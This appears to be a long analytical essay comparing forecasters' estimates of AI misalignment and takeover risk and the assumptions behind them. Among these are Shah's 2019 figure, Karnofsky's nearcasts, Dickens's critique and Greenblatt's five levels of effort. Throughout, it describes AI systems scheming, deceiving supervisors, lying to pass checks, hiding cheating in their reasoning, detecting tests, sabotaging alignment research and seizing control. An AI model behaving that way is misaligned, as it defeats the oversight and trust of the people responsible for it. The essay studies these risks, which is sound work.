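- "No new knowledge" means that researchers discover nothing more about alignment. Companies can still adopt methods that others already use.
- "No wider use" means that each company also keeps to the methods it uses now. It can still apply those methods to find and correct faults in new models.
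- "No fixes" means that a company puts each new model through its existing procedure and releases whatever comes out.

Suppose a company trains its next model on much longer tasks than before. Under its existing procedure, the model has a 40% chance of learning to hide failed steps from its users. A published method, which rivals use but this company does not, would cut that chance to 10%. Ordinary testing and retraining would then correct the fault in half the cases where it appeared.

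| Meaning of "no further progress" | Calculation | Chance that the released model has the fault |
|---|---|---|
| No fixes | 0.40 | 40% |
| No wider use | 0.40 × 0.5 | 20% |
| No new knowledge, and the company adopts the method | 0.10 × 0.5 | 5% |
| No new knowledge, and the company does not adopt it | 0.40 × 0.5 | 20% |

The highest risk in these cases is eight times the lowest, even though nobody discovers anything about alignment in any of them. Assuming "no new knowledge" doesn't give a single estimate without a probability that the company adopts the method. At even odds, the estimate would be 12.5%. An estimate that assumes no scientific progress therefore still depends on how diligent the company is.

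The choice of meaning matters most for people whose optimism depends on iteration. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, told Transformer that developers can "evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models". Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough, argues that alignment is easier than expected because developers can fail many times and learn from their mistakes. He doesn't expect any single new model to gain a decisive advantage, because new models require a lot of capital and improve fairly slowly during training, and progress so far has been very smooth.

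Iteration doesn't help if developers never fix anything, so both men should give a higher estimate under "no fixes" than for the world they expect. Assuming "no new knowledge" also weakens the argument, since learning from a mistake sometimes means inventing a method. Iteration works only while developers can recognise a failure and recover from it. Leike himself says the field is still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Hubinger agrees that the crucial problem will be overseeing systems smarter than people.

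Dalrymple's case depends less on developers repairing individual faults, because he expects models to improve themselves, and more on which training methods companies use. He favours reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI model judges outputs, ideally guided by written principles. He distrusts heavy use of verifiable rewards, where an automatic check decides the score, such as whether a program passes its tests. In the dialogue with Vals, he says that training runs heavy on verifiable rewards, most notably OpenAI's o3, ended up further from robust alignment than those heavy on AI feedback, most notably Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

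This comparison is weak evidence about the rewards, because the two models came from different companies and presumably differed in many other ways. But if Dalrymple is right, "no wider use" would leave some companies using the worse method. He still wants better written principles "across AI developers", which suggests he doesn't think all of them have adopted the good practice.

### The freeze has a date

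Like Cotra's baseline, an assumption of no further progress depends on its date. Estimates that state this assumption in the same words in 2023 and 2026 are therefore conditional on different sets of techniques, even if one person made both.

Let *K*_t be the techniques available in year *t*, and let P_s(*M* | *K*_t) be the probability that someone gives in year *s* for a catastrophe *M*, if developers have only those techniques. The original estimate and the update are then

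P_2023(*M* | *K*_2023) and P_2026(*M* | *K*_2026).

Both the forecaster's beliefs and the available techniques changed between the two estimates. To separate the effects of these changes, the forecaster would also need to publish P_2026(*M* | *K*_2023), their current estimate of the risk given the older techniques.

Suppose someone's estimate fell from 45% in 2023 to 6% in 2026. If they would now say 30% assuming only 2023 techniques, then 15 points of the fall come from learning that the problem was easier than they had thought, and 24 points come from better techniques. If they would now say 8%, almost all of the fall comes from learning. Learning seems to explain most of the fall in Dalrymple's estimate, since he says that models surprised him. But he also credits AI feedback, which he says succeeded widely in 2024, and prefers Anthropic's newest statement of principles for Claude to its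 older ones. We can't tell from his published figures how much learning and better techniques each contributed.

The freeze also applies only to alignment, while the models keep getting more capable. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) claims that models have become more aligned on several measures as they became more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Some of that improvement may come from capability itself, for example if a larger model understands its instructions better. Alignment would then improve even though nobody improved a technique. It is unclear whether this counts as "further progress", and an author who expects a lot of it should say whether the estimate includes it.

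### How training changed between 2023 and 2026

In 2023, Karnofsky's *Success without dignity* described the most capable models as "lots of generative pretraining, tiny amounts of reinforcement learning". He thought this was fairly good news, because such training gives a model many human-like concepts and few chances to score better by deceiving its supervisors. He guessed that the situation would get worse.

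Dalrymple says reinforcement learning has since taken a larger role. By his account, since 2024 developers have used models to generate improved training data for later models, and have built "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. Scores now come from automatic checks and AI judges as well as human ratings. Models also work on longer tasks without supervision.

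Carlsmith's 25% assumes training on long tasks, so it did not apply to the chatbots of 2023. As companies lengthen their training tasks, their models come closer to meeting his conditions. The overall probability of scheming can therefore rise while his conditional estimate stays at 25%, because that estimate applies to more of the models that exist.

Length also matters after training. The host of The Cognitive Revolution worried about models that betray their users once in a thousand long tasks. If each task carries that risk independently, the chance of at least one betrayal in a thousand tasks is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. In response, Dalrymple proposes dividing power among many AI agents with different underlying models, so that no single defector matters. This might work, but it is a decision about deployment, which neither "baseline methods" nor "no further progress" specifies.

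The effect of automatic checks on scheming is less clear. Carlsmith uses "reward" for any signal used to adjust the model in training, so his argument about the number of possible goals applies equally to automatic checks and human ratings. Dalrymple thinks that training on such checks made o3 lie habitually. But a model that lies to pass a check isn't scheming unless it also aims to gain power later. More automatic checking could therefore make misalignment more common without changing the probability of scheming.

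Some changes have made models easier to supervise. Carlsmith suggested making models rely on written reasoning that people can read, which would make it harder for a schemer to plan in secret. Reasoning models do something close to this. However, OpenAI's work on models that concealed their cheating suggests that this safeguard is fragile, and a future design that reasoned in numbers instead of words would remove it.

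Early adversarial training may have become harder, because models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. *Have we already lost?* mentions this trend but says it is still plausible that many test results carry over to real use. It also says that improvised alignment methods have worked for longer than some people expected.

"No further progress" is normally a pessimistic assumption, but it also excludes new techniques that are meant to improve alignment and instead make it worse. Anthropic sometimes uses a method called inoculation prompting, which tells a model during training that breaking the rules is acceptable in the exercise at hand. Dalrymple thinks this is a mistake because it teaches the model that tests are games that don't count. If he is right, freezing techniques before Anthropic adopted this one would have prevented some harm.

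These changes push the risk in different directions. Carlsmith's figure is a single judgement with no separate terms for task length or the source of rewards, so nobody can calculate a 2026 version from it. Carlsmith or someone else would have to judge the risk again with the new recipe in mind.

### When AI systems do the alignment research

Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* in August 2026. If the claim in the title holds widely, "no further progress" becomes much harder to define.

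Using an automated researcher to repair a new model with a known procedure counts as a fix, so "no fixes" forbids it, but "no new knowledge" permits it. "No wider use" permits it only if the company was already using automated researchers on the day of the freeze, so an estimate from January 2026 could exclude work that an estimate from September includes. If the automated researcher invents a procedure, even "no new knowledge" forbids the company from using it.

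That last case makes the freeze rather artificial. One of the frozen techniques would be a system for producing new techniques, so developers would have to switch it off or ignore what it found to keep the set of techniques fixed. Few companies would do either. Dalrymple avoids the problem by including self-improvement in his default trajectory, but this makes his 5–8% a poor guide to what would happen if no new techniques were developed.

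Companies also might not be able to trust the research. Carlsmith thinks schemers are especially dangerous partly because they might sabotage efforts to align later models while people are still in control. An automated researcher can show that it reduces failures people know how to measure, but this is weaker evidence about failures a model is hiding, particularly if the researcher and the model share the same flaw. Carlsmith suggests that alignment work may not need models with long-term goals. If so, companies could partly address the problem by giving the work to systems that are less likely to scheme.

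### A similar baseline and the opposite answer

Jeremy Gillen and Peter Barnett argued in 2024 that, without fundamental advances, training powerful AI leads by default to misalignment and catastrophe. Their baseline resembles the one the press attached to Dalrymple's figure, but they reach the opposite conclusion.

Their argument is about AI that can greatly speed up scientific research. They think it would be extremely hard to keep such a system safely constrained and still get useful work out of it. As in Cotra's story, a misaligned system would wait until it could safely act against people, and meanwhile it might delay or sabotage the work, or gain skills. They don't think better use of known methods would solve this, because they expect existing proposals for controlling misaligned systems to be inadequate too.

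Critics replied that AI systems could become rich by trading lawfully, would have little reason to rob people who posed no threat to them, and would want secure property rights for themselves. The counterargument is that a group of AI systems able to take everything could share it among themselves, and that people would eventually have almost nothing to offer in trade. This dispute bears on how often misalignment ends in catastrophe, but not on whether the systems are misaligned.

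Gillen and Barnett may disagree with Dalrymple partly because they wrote two years before his revision and had not seen the models that changed his mind. Another possible reason is that they judged control methods against developers' current level of caution, which is an assumption about behaviour. More careful companies might do better with the same methods.

But these differences probably don't explain all of it. Dalrymple and Alfour argued in the same month about the same generation of models. Alfour denied that either people or language models had discovered any general concept of goodness, and said human morals fail badly outside familiar situations. Better conduct by AI companies would not settle that disagreement.

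Dalrymple agrees that a powerful system trained from scratch by reinforcement learning could be cold and amoral, and he calls prior exposure to human literature "extremely cruxy" for his optimism. So his main technical disagreement with the pessimists may be over whether the values a model picks up from human writing in pre-training survive the later training that makes it good at difficult research. Developers could test part of this by training copies of one pre-trained model with different amounts and kinds of reinforcement learning and comparing how they behave. This experiment wouldn't resolve Leike's and Hubinger's worry about systems smarter than the people testing them.

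## Business as usual: Shah's 90% and Karnofsky's near-term scenarios

Some forecasters assume that alignment research will continue and that developers will keep behaving much as they do now. One of the more hopeful estimates based on these assumptions comes from Rohin Shah, who was a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley in August 2019. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019) reports his very rough guess of a 90% chance that advanced AI will not cause human extinction by acting against people, even if current longtermists do nothing more about it. Longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future, and many people working on AI catastrophe at the time were longtermists.

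Near the end of the interview, Shah said he was imagining a world in which the AI safety field vanishes but its existing work survives. That world still has conscientious AI researchers who work on safety problems without any influence from effective altruism or the rationalist community, two movements closely tied to the field. He thinks things would still be fine because these researchers would notice failures and correct them.

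Shah's condition removes only one group's future effort. The remaining researchers can still invent techniques, and he expects them to respond well to warning signs. Cotra's baseline assumes companies make only a naive safety effort, so his 10% and her "more likely than not" are estimates for very different developers.

### Why Shah expected developers to fix problems

Shah's main reason was that AI would probably improve gradually, so systems would fail in less severe ways before they became capable of causing extinction. He expected researchers to respond by fixing the underlying fault, not just patching the symptom and releasing the system again. He knew that others would doubt researchers would do this, and said he wasn't sure why their intuitions differed from his.

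Shah thought that if AI caused extinction, it would almost certainly be through deception. He would be very surprised if nobody had caught an AI system deceiving people before then. An interviewer asked whether developers might misread such a failure and release a bigger system that deceived them better. Shah found this unlikely but admitted he had no particular argument against it. Cotra's story depends on this possibility, since Magma sees the early attempts at deception, penalises them and ends up with a more patient model.

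Shah's precedent was AI fairness, where a great deal of research followed once people noticed that AI systems treated some groups unfairly. Companies kept deploying the systems during that research, and Shah thought they were right to, because the benefits outweighed the harm. The example supports his claim that research follows a visible problem. It is much weaker evidence that companies would hold a system back while the research was going on, which might be necessary if a model were close to being able to take over.

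Shah also expected competition to do less damage than many of his colleagues did. In a nuclear standoff, each side gains something from being able to destroy the other, but a company that causes extinction is destroyed too. Racing a little faster gives a company slightly more power while slightly raising the risk of losing everything, so he thought caution was in every developer's interest. He would worry more if developers disagreed about whether the danger was real, or if a small lead could bring decisive power. The first exception is important because the developers he was describing did disagree, and a company that sees no danger has no reason to give up speed for safety.

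His other reasons were about the technology. He expected more capable systems to become easier to understand, because they would use concepts people also use, such as objects, causes and deception. He also doubted that future systems would divide neatly into a goal and a general intelligence that serves it, as many classic arguments for AI risk assume. He said this doubt mostly lowered his confidence in those arguments and wasn't much of a reason to expect safety.

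Everything he said about developers depends on AI improving gradually. If AI went from below human level to far above it within a week, Shah put the chance of doom at about 70%, with even less confidence than in his other numbers. The two figures together limit how likely he could have thought such a jump was. If *f* is its probability and *r* is the risk when progress is gradual, then

0.10 = 0.70*f* + *r*(1 − *f*)

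Since *r* can't be negative, *f* can't be more than one in seven. If *f* is 10%, *r* is about 3%, and sudden jumps account for seven of the ten percentage points of risk. Shah didn't make this calculation, and it treats his numbers as more exact than they are. He later wrote that at another time of day he might have said 80% or 95%. Still, the calculation suggests that most of the risk he saw was in worlds where developers would have no time to correct anything.

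### How the condition changed in reporting

A forum commenter who was collecting risk estimates noticed that Shah's 90% had appeared with three different descriptions.

| Where it appeared | Wording of the condition | What it implies about developers |
|---|---|---|
| The interviewer's question | "without additional intervention by us doing safety research" | Everyone outside "us" carries on, but "us" has no clear boundary |
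| The interview summary | "without any additional intervention from current longtermists" | Developers and ordinary researchers carry on, and may do more as problems appear |
| A later post | "without additional intervention" | Unclear: perhaps nobody adds any safety effort at all |

Omitting "from current longtermists" makes the last version much stronger than anything Shah claimed. A reader could take it to mean that AI will probably be safe even if companies do nothing further about safety, but Shah's optimism depended on their doing something. If, for illustration, ordinary researchers would catch and fix three out of four faults that would otherwise cause extinction, a 10% risk with their help would be a 40% risk without it.

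The outcome given a 90% chance also changed between versions. The interviewer asked whether things would "go well", the summary refers to extinction caused by AI systems working against people, and the later post says only that AI will be "safe". People could avoid extinction but lose all control over their future, and that would hardly count as going well. The commenter pointed out that if 90% were right for every version, AI would have almost no chance of causing a disaster other than extinction.

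Shah replied that the summary had the best wording of the three. At his request, the interviewers had also added a note that he was considering only AI systems that pursue goals other than ours. But his own written summary of the interview described the estimate more loosely, as a 90% chance that AI would not cause "x-risk", a term that normally includes permanent disasters short of extinction.

### The other interviews of 2019

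AI Impacts also interviewed Paul Christiano, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Adam Gleave. All three, like Shah, expected mainstream AI researchers to try to fix the problem as evidence of it grew. Their agreement isn't very strong evidence, because AI Impacts had chosen people who might argue that AI would be safe by default.

Christiano estimated that AI risk reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%, and that a concerted effort by longtermists could bring this down to 5%. The difference between the two figures shows how much he thought the effort would help, which Shah's single figure doesn't. Christiano's figures measure lost expected value, not the probability of extinction, so a 10% chance of losing everything and a 20% chance of losing half would both count as 10%.

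Gleave put about a 10% chance on the problem being as hard as in a caricature of MIRI's position, where only designs built on mathematical principles are safe. He thought AI researchers were neglecting safety because it seemed premature, and that they would work on it later. He would worry more if there were an arms race, and less if researchers took up the relevant problems without prompting. Hanson expected progress to be slow and piecemeal, perhaps over centuries. He thought about a hundred people should watch the problem, and that most work on it would be wasted until someone had a concrete design to study.

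By 2026, Christiano expected AI to improve much faster in 2027 and 2028 as it automates AI research, according to a description of his Hinton Lectures by 80,000 Hours, which publishes a podcast about AI risk. Faster improvement would leave developers less time to notice, understand and repair a fault, even without the kind of sudden jump Shah feared.

### Shah's view in 2026

Shah now leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. He told 80,000 Hours that catastrophic misalignment is plausible enough to justify a lot of work, but that no argument he has seen shows that it is the likely result. Play Podcasts lists the episode under 2 June 2026, but its host, Wiblin, says it was recorded on 4 December 2025, so Shah was speaking before the incidents and pauses of 2026.

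One of his reasons is the length of training tasks, which also matters in Carlsmith's account. He accepts that companies might easily train models to deceive them, but he expects reinforcement learning on tasks that last a week, or a month at most. A model trained this way should learn to grab reward within that period, not to plan a takeover. But he knows of no argument that rules out short-term deception growing into long-term ambition.

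He also still expects to see many of the problems in advance and make progress on them. But he concedes Cotra's point that a model might behave well until it has enough power to succeed. The good behaviour of today's models reassures him very little, because they are not yet the superhuman systems that worried him.

Shah now describes companies less favorably, or at least in more detail. He says outsiders should think of AI companies as "apathetic". They do care about safety, but a model like Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, and a change that improves one can damage others in ways nobody predicted. A company can therefore make only a few safety improvements at a time. Shah's team can recommend against a launch, but Google's chief executive can overrule it.

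The first of Shah's reasons from 2019 was that researchers would repair faults instead of patching them. But he now says that when a problem appears after release, DeepMind mostly adjusts filters outside the model, which staff can aim at particular prompts, because the model itself is the hardest part to change. A filter may be a sensible first response, and the company can retrain the next model properly, but a company short of time could easily stop at the filter. An earlier episode, 80,000 Hours' *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, also made the point that knowing how to align a model isn't enough, because managers have to choose the right methods and apply them properly.

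The 2019 condition would also mean something different today. Wiblin introduced Shah as one of the more influential people to come out of the AI safety community, and Shah thinks company safety teams are probably the biggest technical force for making AI systems safe. If longtermists stopped work tomorrow, some of those teams would presumably lose staff, perhaps including their leaders. Removing the safety field in 2026 would therefore change the developers themselves, whereas in 2019 it would have left them more or less intact, so the 90% is not a sound forecast for companies as they are now.

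### Transformative AI in a world like today's

To limit uncertainty about the future, Karnofsky assumes that transformative AI arrives in a world otherwise much like the present one, and asks what would happen. He calls this "nearcasting", after political models that project who would win an election held today. One commenter found the comparison "pretty fake", since election models have a track record and nearcasts don't. Karnofsky expects any nearcast to look silly in some respects later.

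Karnofsky still thinks the method is useful because the present is easier to picture in detail than the world of 2050. If transformative AI comes soon, the picture will be fairly accurate, and people will have had little time to prepare. Forecasters can also repeat the exercise every few years and see how their conclusions change. He does not assume that the world will stay this way, so the result is not a forecast.

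Karnofsky's main nearcast borrows the hypothetical company Magma from Cotra but relaxes her assumption that it never pauses. Magma's leaders know they could build transformative AI within about a year. They can hold a system back for 6 to 24 months, and choose how to use that time, without expecting a rival to release a similar, less safe one in the meantime. This may be because Magma is well ahead or because its closest rivals are equally cautious.

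A nearcast also assumes that the world changes very quickly from something like the present to something radically different. Karnofsky says this is a key way in which reality will probably differ from a nearcast. Shah's 90% therefore doesn't apply to a nearcast, because he assumed gradual progress.

### Karnofsky's "minimal-dignity" future

In another scenario, Karnofsky assumes that the groups and research fields focused on existential risk from misaligned AI hardly grow in size or influence and produce no very surprising insights. He calls this a "minimal-dignity" future and thinks humanity would still have a "nontrivial" chance of avoiding an AI takeover, meaning something like more than 10%.

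Karnofsky's condition, like Shah's, limits what a community does but not what companies do. Karnofsky can imagine companies that aren't very concerned about takeover still testing models intensively to avoid lawsuits, or training some models to report on the dangers of others. If such measures happened to be enough to make the first systems of roughly human ability behave well, companies and governments could use those systems to do alignment research, collect evidence of danger and enforce safety standards. Well-behaved systems might then outnumber dangerous ones.

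He knows this depends on luck, and names three common objections:

- AI could become far more capable than its supervisors before anyone has safe human-level systems to help.
- Human-level ability might be very hard to get without dangerous ambitions.
- A few misaligned systems might be able to do more damage than many aligned ones could prevent.

Karnofsky thinks each of these objections is less than 50% likely to hold. If they were independent and each just under 50% likely, the chance that none of them held would be a little over 12%. He doesn't make this calculation, and the objections are probably related, which would raise the figure. But someone can think each objection is probably wrong and still conclude that together they leave only a modest chance of success.

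Karnofsky's "more than 10%" is easy to misread beside Shah's figure because it is a minimum chance of success, consistent with any risk of takeover below 90%. He was arguing against people who thought humanity was almost certainly doomed, so he needed only a minimum. The safety field also seems to have progressed since then. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky, who had by then joined Anthropic, listed 39 projects he wanted people to take on. According to the episode's introduction, AI safety work once consisted mostly of theory and persuasion but now includes a lot of practical work with clear goals.

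### Companies that respond, but not enough

Karnofsky's failure story most directly concerns the point Shah was least sure about. The companies in it notice problems and respond to each one, but their responses don't deal with the cause.

The scenario begins with ordinary products, such as AI systems that answer customers' questions. When these systems give false or harmful answers, companies recreate the conditions that produced them and train the systems to behave better. Incidents become rarer, and some people conclude that the market has taken care of safety, since nobody can sell a product that misbehaves.

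Later systems do more ambitious work, and the faults become more serious. In one incident an AI system steals money, and specialists examine it for about a week but can't explain why. The companies respond with more training of the same kind. A manager points to a chart showing fewer incidents as models become more powerful. A worried colleague gives Cotra's answer, that the models may just be getting better at not being caught.

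The colleague then suggests waiting until they can show that the risk is low. The manager says a less cautious company would go ahead anyway. When the colleague proposes regulation, the manager says other countries would catch up. The manager responds similarly to requests for better security and a larger budget for speculative safety research, because the company has to stay ahead. Karnofsky imagines this argument happening many times at many companies, usually with the same result. In his scenario, development continues even when many people call for a halt and better tools suggest that a randomly chosen AI system wants as much power as it can get.

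Shah's researchers and Karnofsky's companies both respond to warning signs, and for several years they might look the same to an outsider. But only Shah's researchers find out why a fault occurred before releasing a stronger system. Karnofsky doesn't estimate the probability of his story and says its details are very unlikely to come true. He also thinks misalignment might be "pretty much a non-issue", in which case the same careless companies would do little harm through misalignment.

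### Dickens on the current trajectory

Dickens can't see how the risk of extinction could be below 25% on the current trajectory. In his March 2026 essay, he says the work on alignment is more like the world's response to COVID than like the Apollo programme, where engineers checked minute details and planned for remote possibilities.

Most of his evidence is about how companies behave. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard of their safety practices, gives every company failing grades in almost every category. He says investment in AI capabilities is more than 100 times investment in safety. Companies promise to meet a safety requirement in the future, then drop the promise when it becomes hard to keep. His main example is Anthropic, which in February 2026 removed its commitments to pause development under certain conditions. Companies also lobby against safety laws, and every company with an alignment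 plan intends to rely on AI to do the alignment research. For comparison, he says cryptographers usually spend two to five years trying to break a new algorithm before anyone relies on it.

Much of this evidence is about companies' diligence, and it makes a fairly persuasive case that they are less careful than the stakes justify. It doesn't establish the 25% figure by itself, because that figure also requires a judgment about how hard alignment is.

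Shah accepts much of the same evidence as Dickens. AI Lab Watch is his favourite scorecard, although he vouches for only some of its conclusions. He also says that company commitments aren't binding, citing Anthropic's earlier revisions of its safety policy. He thinks Anthropic was right to weaken that language because the best safety measures change as research advances. Dickens, however, sees later changes to the policy as proof that nobody should trust the company. They also disagree about motives and about what good conduct would be. But if both expect companies to make limited efforts and keep few promises, much of their disagreement must come from how dangerous they think such companies' models would be.

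Dickens would accept a figure below 25% if companies still raced but took the problem seriously and invested accordingly. His 25% minimum therefore assumes that companies will remain about as careless as they are now.

### Frozen practice or continued trend

"Business as usual" can mean that developers keep doing what they do today (frozen practice) or that their practice keeps changing as it has in recent years (continued trend). The choice can change an estimate a great deal.

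In an invented example, a company has a 20% chance of missing a serious fault in its newest model, and its safety team has been doubling in size every two years. The chance of missing a fault rises by half when the amount of checking per team member doubles, and falls by a third when that amount halves. Over the next four years, the models take on so many new kinds of work that the total amount of checking grows eightfold.

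| Assumption about the next four years | Load per person | Chance of missing a serious fault |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the team nor the models change | Same as now | 20% |
| The models advance and the team stays the same size | 8 times | 68% |
| The models advance and the team keeps growing | 2 times | 30% |
| The team keeps growing and the models stay the same | One quarter | 9% |

Forecasters who assume that practice is frozen usually still expect models to improve, so they would put the risk here at 68%. A forecaster who assumes that the trend continues would put it at 30%, while agreeing with them about the company, the models and the value of a larger team. Both figures are higher than today's 20% because the amount of checking needed grows faster than the team. Someone who noticed only that safety teams were growing might expect the risk to fall to 9%.

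Assuming that a practice stays constant also requires deciding how to measure it. A company could keep its safety team at 50 people or at 5% of its workforce, but if the workforce quadruples, the team quadruples only in the second case. Headcount may matter less over time, because Shah expects AI systems to speed up alignment research about as much as they speed up other AI research, as long as companies are willing to spend computing power on it. The trend to watch would then be the share of computing power that companies spend on alignment research.

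The difference between the two readings grows with time. In the example, after one year the chance of missing a fault is 27% if the team stays the same size and 22% if it keeps growing, a gap of five percentage points instead of 38. Assuming that practice stays frozen is therefore a reasonable simplification for someone who expects transformative AI very soon, which is also when Karnofsky thinks nearcasts are most realistic. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* similarly distinguishes a path where AGI arrives before the main decision-making institutions have changed much from one where AI has already transformed the economy and become a much bigger political issue by then. On the second path, a forecast based on today's practice would be badly out of date.

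Trends can also point in opposite directions. Practical safety work has expanded, if Karnofsky's list of projects is representative, while some of the written commitments that Dickens cites have weakened. A forecaster who extends the first trend will probably reach a lower misalignment estimate than one who extends the second, and both could say they were describing the current trajectory.

Shah's 2019 estimate assumed that researchers would stay willing to fix the faults they could see, and would do more as those faults became more serious. Neither reading quite fits this, because he didn't assume that researchers would keep their current methods or that their effort would grow at its recent rate. Under his assumption, a company's small safety effort in a quiet year is weak evidence of what it would do after a frightening one. Shah named evidence that could change his mind about this assumption,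 including historical studies of how people have handled new technologies and analyses of how AI researchers deal with problems.

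## Five levels of effort: Greenblatt's estimates from 7% to 75%

Shah and Dickens each gave a figure based on one view of how hard developers will try. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimated the risk of AI takeover for each of five levels of effort, from 7% at the highest to 75% at the lowest. He labels the levels A to E, from most to least political will, meaning how much governments, company leaders and staff will give up to reduce the risk.

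| Plan | Who is committed to reducing the risk | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | Take about ten years, with heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled rise in AI capability |
| B | The US government | Secure one to three years of lead time and spend it on focused safety work |
| C | The leadership of the leading AI company | Spend the company's lead of two to nine months on misalignment, then make a fast and possibly improvised handoff to AI systems |
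| D | A small team inside the company | Use a limited share of the computing power to get research done and prepare a plausibly safe handoff |
| E | Almost nobody | Very little safety work, so the main task is to build political will |

Lead time is how long a developer can slow down before a rival overtakes it. A handoff is the point when people let AI systems make the strategic decisions and do nearly all the work of building and aligning their successors.

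Greenblatt's 7% and 75% estimates are more than ten times apart, even though both reflect the same view of the technology. He would have looked about as calm as Dalrymple if he had published only the 7%, and at least as worried as Cotra with only the 75%.

"Ten times" is a slightly arbitrary measure of the gap. The chance of avoiding takeover is 93% under Plan A and 25% under Plan E, less than a factor of four. The odds of takeover differ by a factor of about forty.

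Greenblatt's remark that risk is "very elastic" to effort refers to an effect of this size. Transformer also quotes him as saying that the risk would probably be lower "if the world was trying very hard". In economics, demand is elastic if it changes a lot when the price changes a little. Greenblatt's figures don't give an elasticity in that strict sense, because effort has no unit and going from Plan E to Plan A is about as large a change in effort as most people can imagine.

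### How the overall figure fits

Greenblatt also gave overall estimates in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, a conversation with Shlegeris. He put the chance of misaligned AI takeover at about 35%, "just unconditional", and the chance of any catastrophic outcome, including takeover and power grabs by people who would do terrible things, at about 50%.

The 35% should be the average of the risks under the five plans, weighted by how likely each plan is. Even the two extreme figures limit what those weights can be. If every plan other than E were as safe as Plan A, an overall risk of 35% would require a probability *e* for Plan E such that

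0.75*e* + 0.07(1 − *e*) = 0.35

which gives *e* = 0.28 / 0.68, or about 41%. The other plans are presumably riskier than Plan A, so Greenblatt can't consistently think that Plan E is more likely than that. By the same reasoning, he can't give Plan A more than about 59%.

Given a probability for each plan, the overall 35% estimate also implies an average risk for Plans B, C and D. Suppose Plans A and E each have a 10% chance. Plan A then contributes 0.10 × 7, or 0.7 percentage points, and Plan E contributes 0.10 × 75, or 7.5 points. The other 26.8 points come from Plans B, C and D, which share the remaining 80% of the probability, so their average risk is 26.8 / 0.80, or about 34%. The plan probabilities are invented for this example, and only the 7%, 75% and 35% are Greenblatt's.

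| Chance of Plan A | Chance of Plan E | Average risk under Plans B, C and D, if the overall risk is 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 19% |
| 10% | 10% | 34% |
| 30% | 10% | 42% |

The 35% figure is consistent with the 7% and the 75%, but also with very different views about what a moderately careful company could achieve.

He may not have held all three figures at the same time. The podcast took five months to edit, so he could have given the 35% before he published the plans.

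The 35% is harder to reconcile with a later document, a rough supplement to *AI 2040* that Greenblatt wrote with Thomas Larsen about what a responsible company should do under Plan C. *AI 2040* is a long scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Greenblatt is one of its six named authors (Tremlett, 2026). According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of the supplement by another writer, Greenblatt and Larsen say that misaligned takeover is "arguably the most likely outcome" even if the company follows their advice, and they expect companies to do something "much less reasonable" in practice.

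Suppose "most likely" means a risk of at least 50% under Plan C, and therefore also under Plans D and E. Let *w* be the combined probability of those three plans. Since Plans A and B carry a risk of at least 7%, an overall figure of 35% requires

0.50*w* + 0.07(1 − *w*) ≤ 0.35

so *w* can be at most about 65%. Greenblatt would have to give at least a 35% chance to one of the two plans in which governments step in, which seems high for someone who expects companies to fall short of Plan C. The statements fit together better if "most likely" means only that takeover is likelier than any other single outcome. Greenblatt may also have become more pessimistic, or the phrase may be closer to Larsen's view than to his. The supplement describes itself as internal research notes, so it would be a mistake to read the wording as a revised estimate.

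Daniel Kokotajlo, another author of the scenario, thinks loss of control is more likely than not under current race conditions, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. His estimate applies only to those conditions, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with Greenblatt's 35%.

### What changes from one plan to the next

Plan A and Plan E differ in more than developers' conduct. Under Plan A, governments do much more and everyone has far more time. Plan A's ten years are 13 to 60 times as long as the lead in Plan C.

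Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes how the 2026 scenario would produce that time. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of AI chips, trace about 98.5% of existing chips, and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. Existing companies keep training and selling AI systems, but only in monitored facilities and below a capability ceiling that the two governments raise together. In the mid-2030s, the governments hold the ceiling at roughly the level of the best human experts. They then use systems at that level to work on alignment for years before anyone builds a superintelligence, around 2040.

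A company in this scenario might care no more about AI takeover than a company in Plan D, but it would behave differently because it had inspectors on site and its rivals faced the same limits. A forecaster therefore can't estimate how careful developers will be without also making an assumption about what governments will do.

The 7% also may not apply to this version of the plan. Greenblatt gave that estimate in October 2025, nine months before the scenario appeared. The American government in the scenario makes only good decisions, while real governments with the same political will would make mistakes. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

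Some of the remaining risk under Plan A presumably comes from limits on how long such an agreement can last. Astral Codex Ten mentions the nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely lasted two years. A country might use its hidden 1.5% of chips to secretly train a dangerous system, although by the scenario's estimate this would take more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms would also eventually let small groups build systems that only giant data centres can train today, so delaying past a certain point would add risk.

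Under Plan C, the time comes from the company's own lead. The 2026 supplement puts that lead at 1 to 12 months, a wider range than in the 2025 plans. It assumes the company's leaders will slow down for several months even if that requires great sacrifices, but that they lean towards carrying on and will accept a large risk of takeover to improve their chance of winning. This is much less caution than many readers would expect from a "responsible" company. Buck Shlegeris, Greenblatt's colleague at Redwood, has described a standard under which a developer would want less than a 1% chance of its AI systems escaping in the first year of use. He doubts that companies will hold themselves to it.

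The value of a month depends partly on when the company uses it. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* explains that the default advice is to keep scaling until the systems could automate both AI research and safety research, and then pause. More capable systems can do more of the safety work, so the same pause achieves more. If AI doubled the speed of safety research, six months would produce as much research as a year does without it, and a tenfold speedup would raise that to five years. These multiples are illustrative, and the real gain would probably be smaller because people still have to understand the results well enough to trust them.

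The supplement predicts that companies will get this timing wrong. It expects them to scale past the point where they should pause, and to put off deliberately handing over control because they want to stay in the loop. Control would then drift to the AI systems anyway as people become too slow to follow events. Two companies with equal goodwill and an equal lead could therefore face quite different risks if one uses its lead badly. Political will doesn't capture this difference because it measures only how much a company is prepared to spend.

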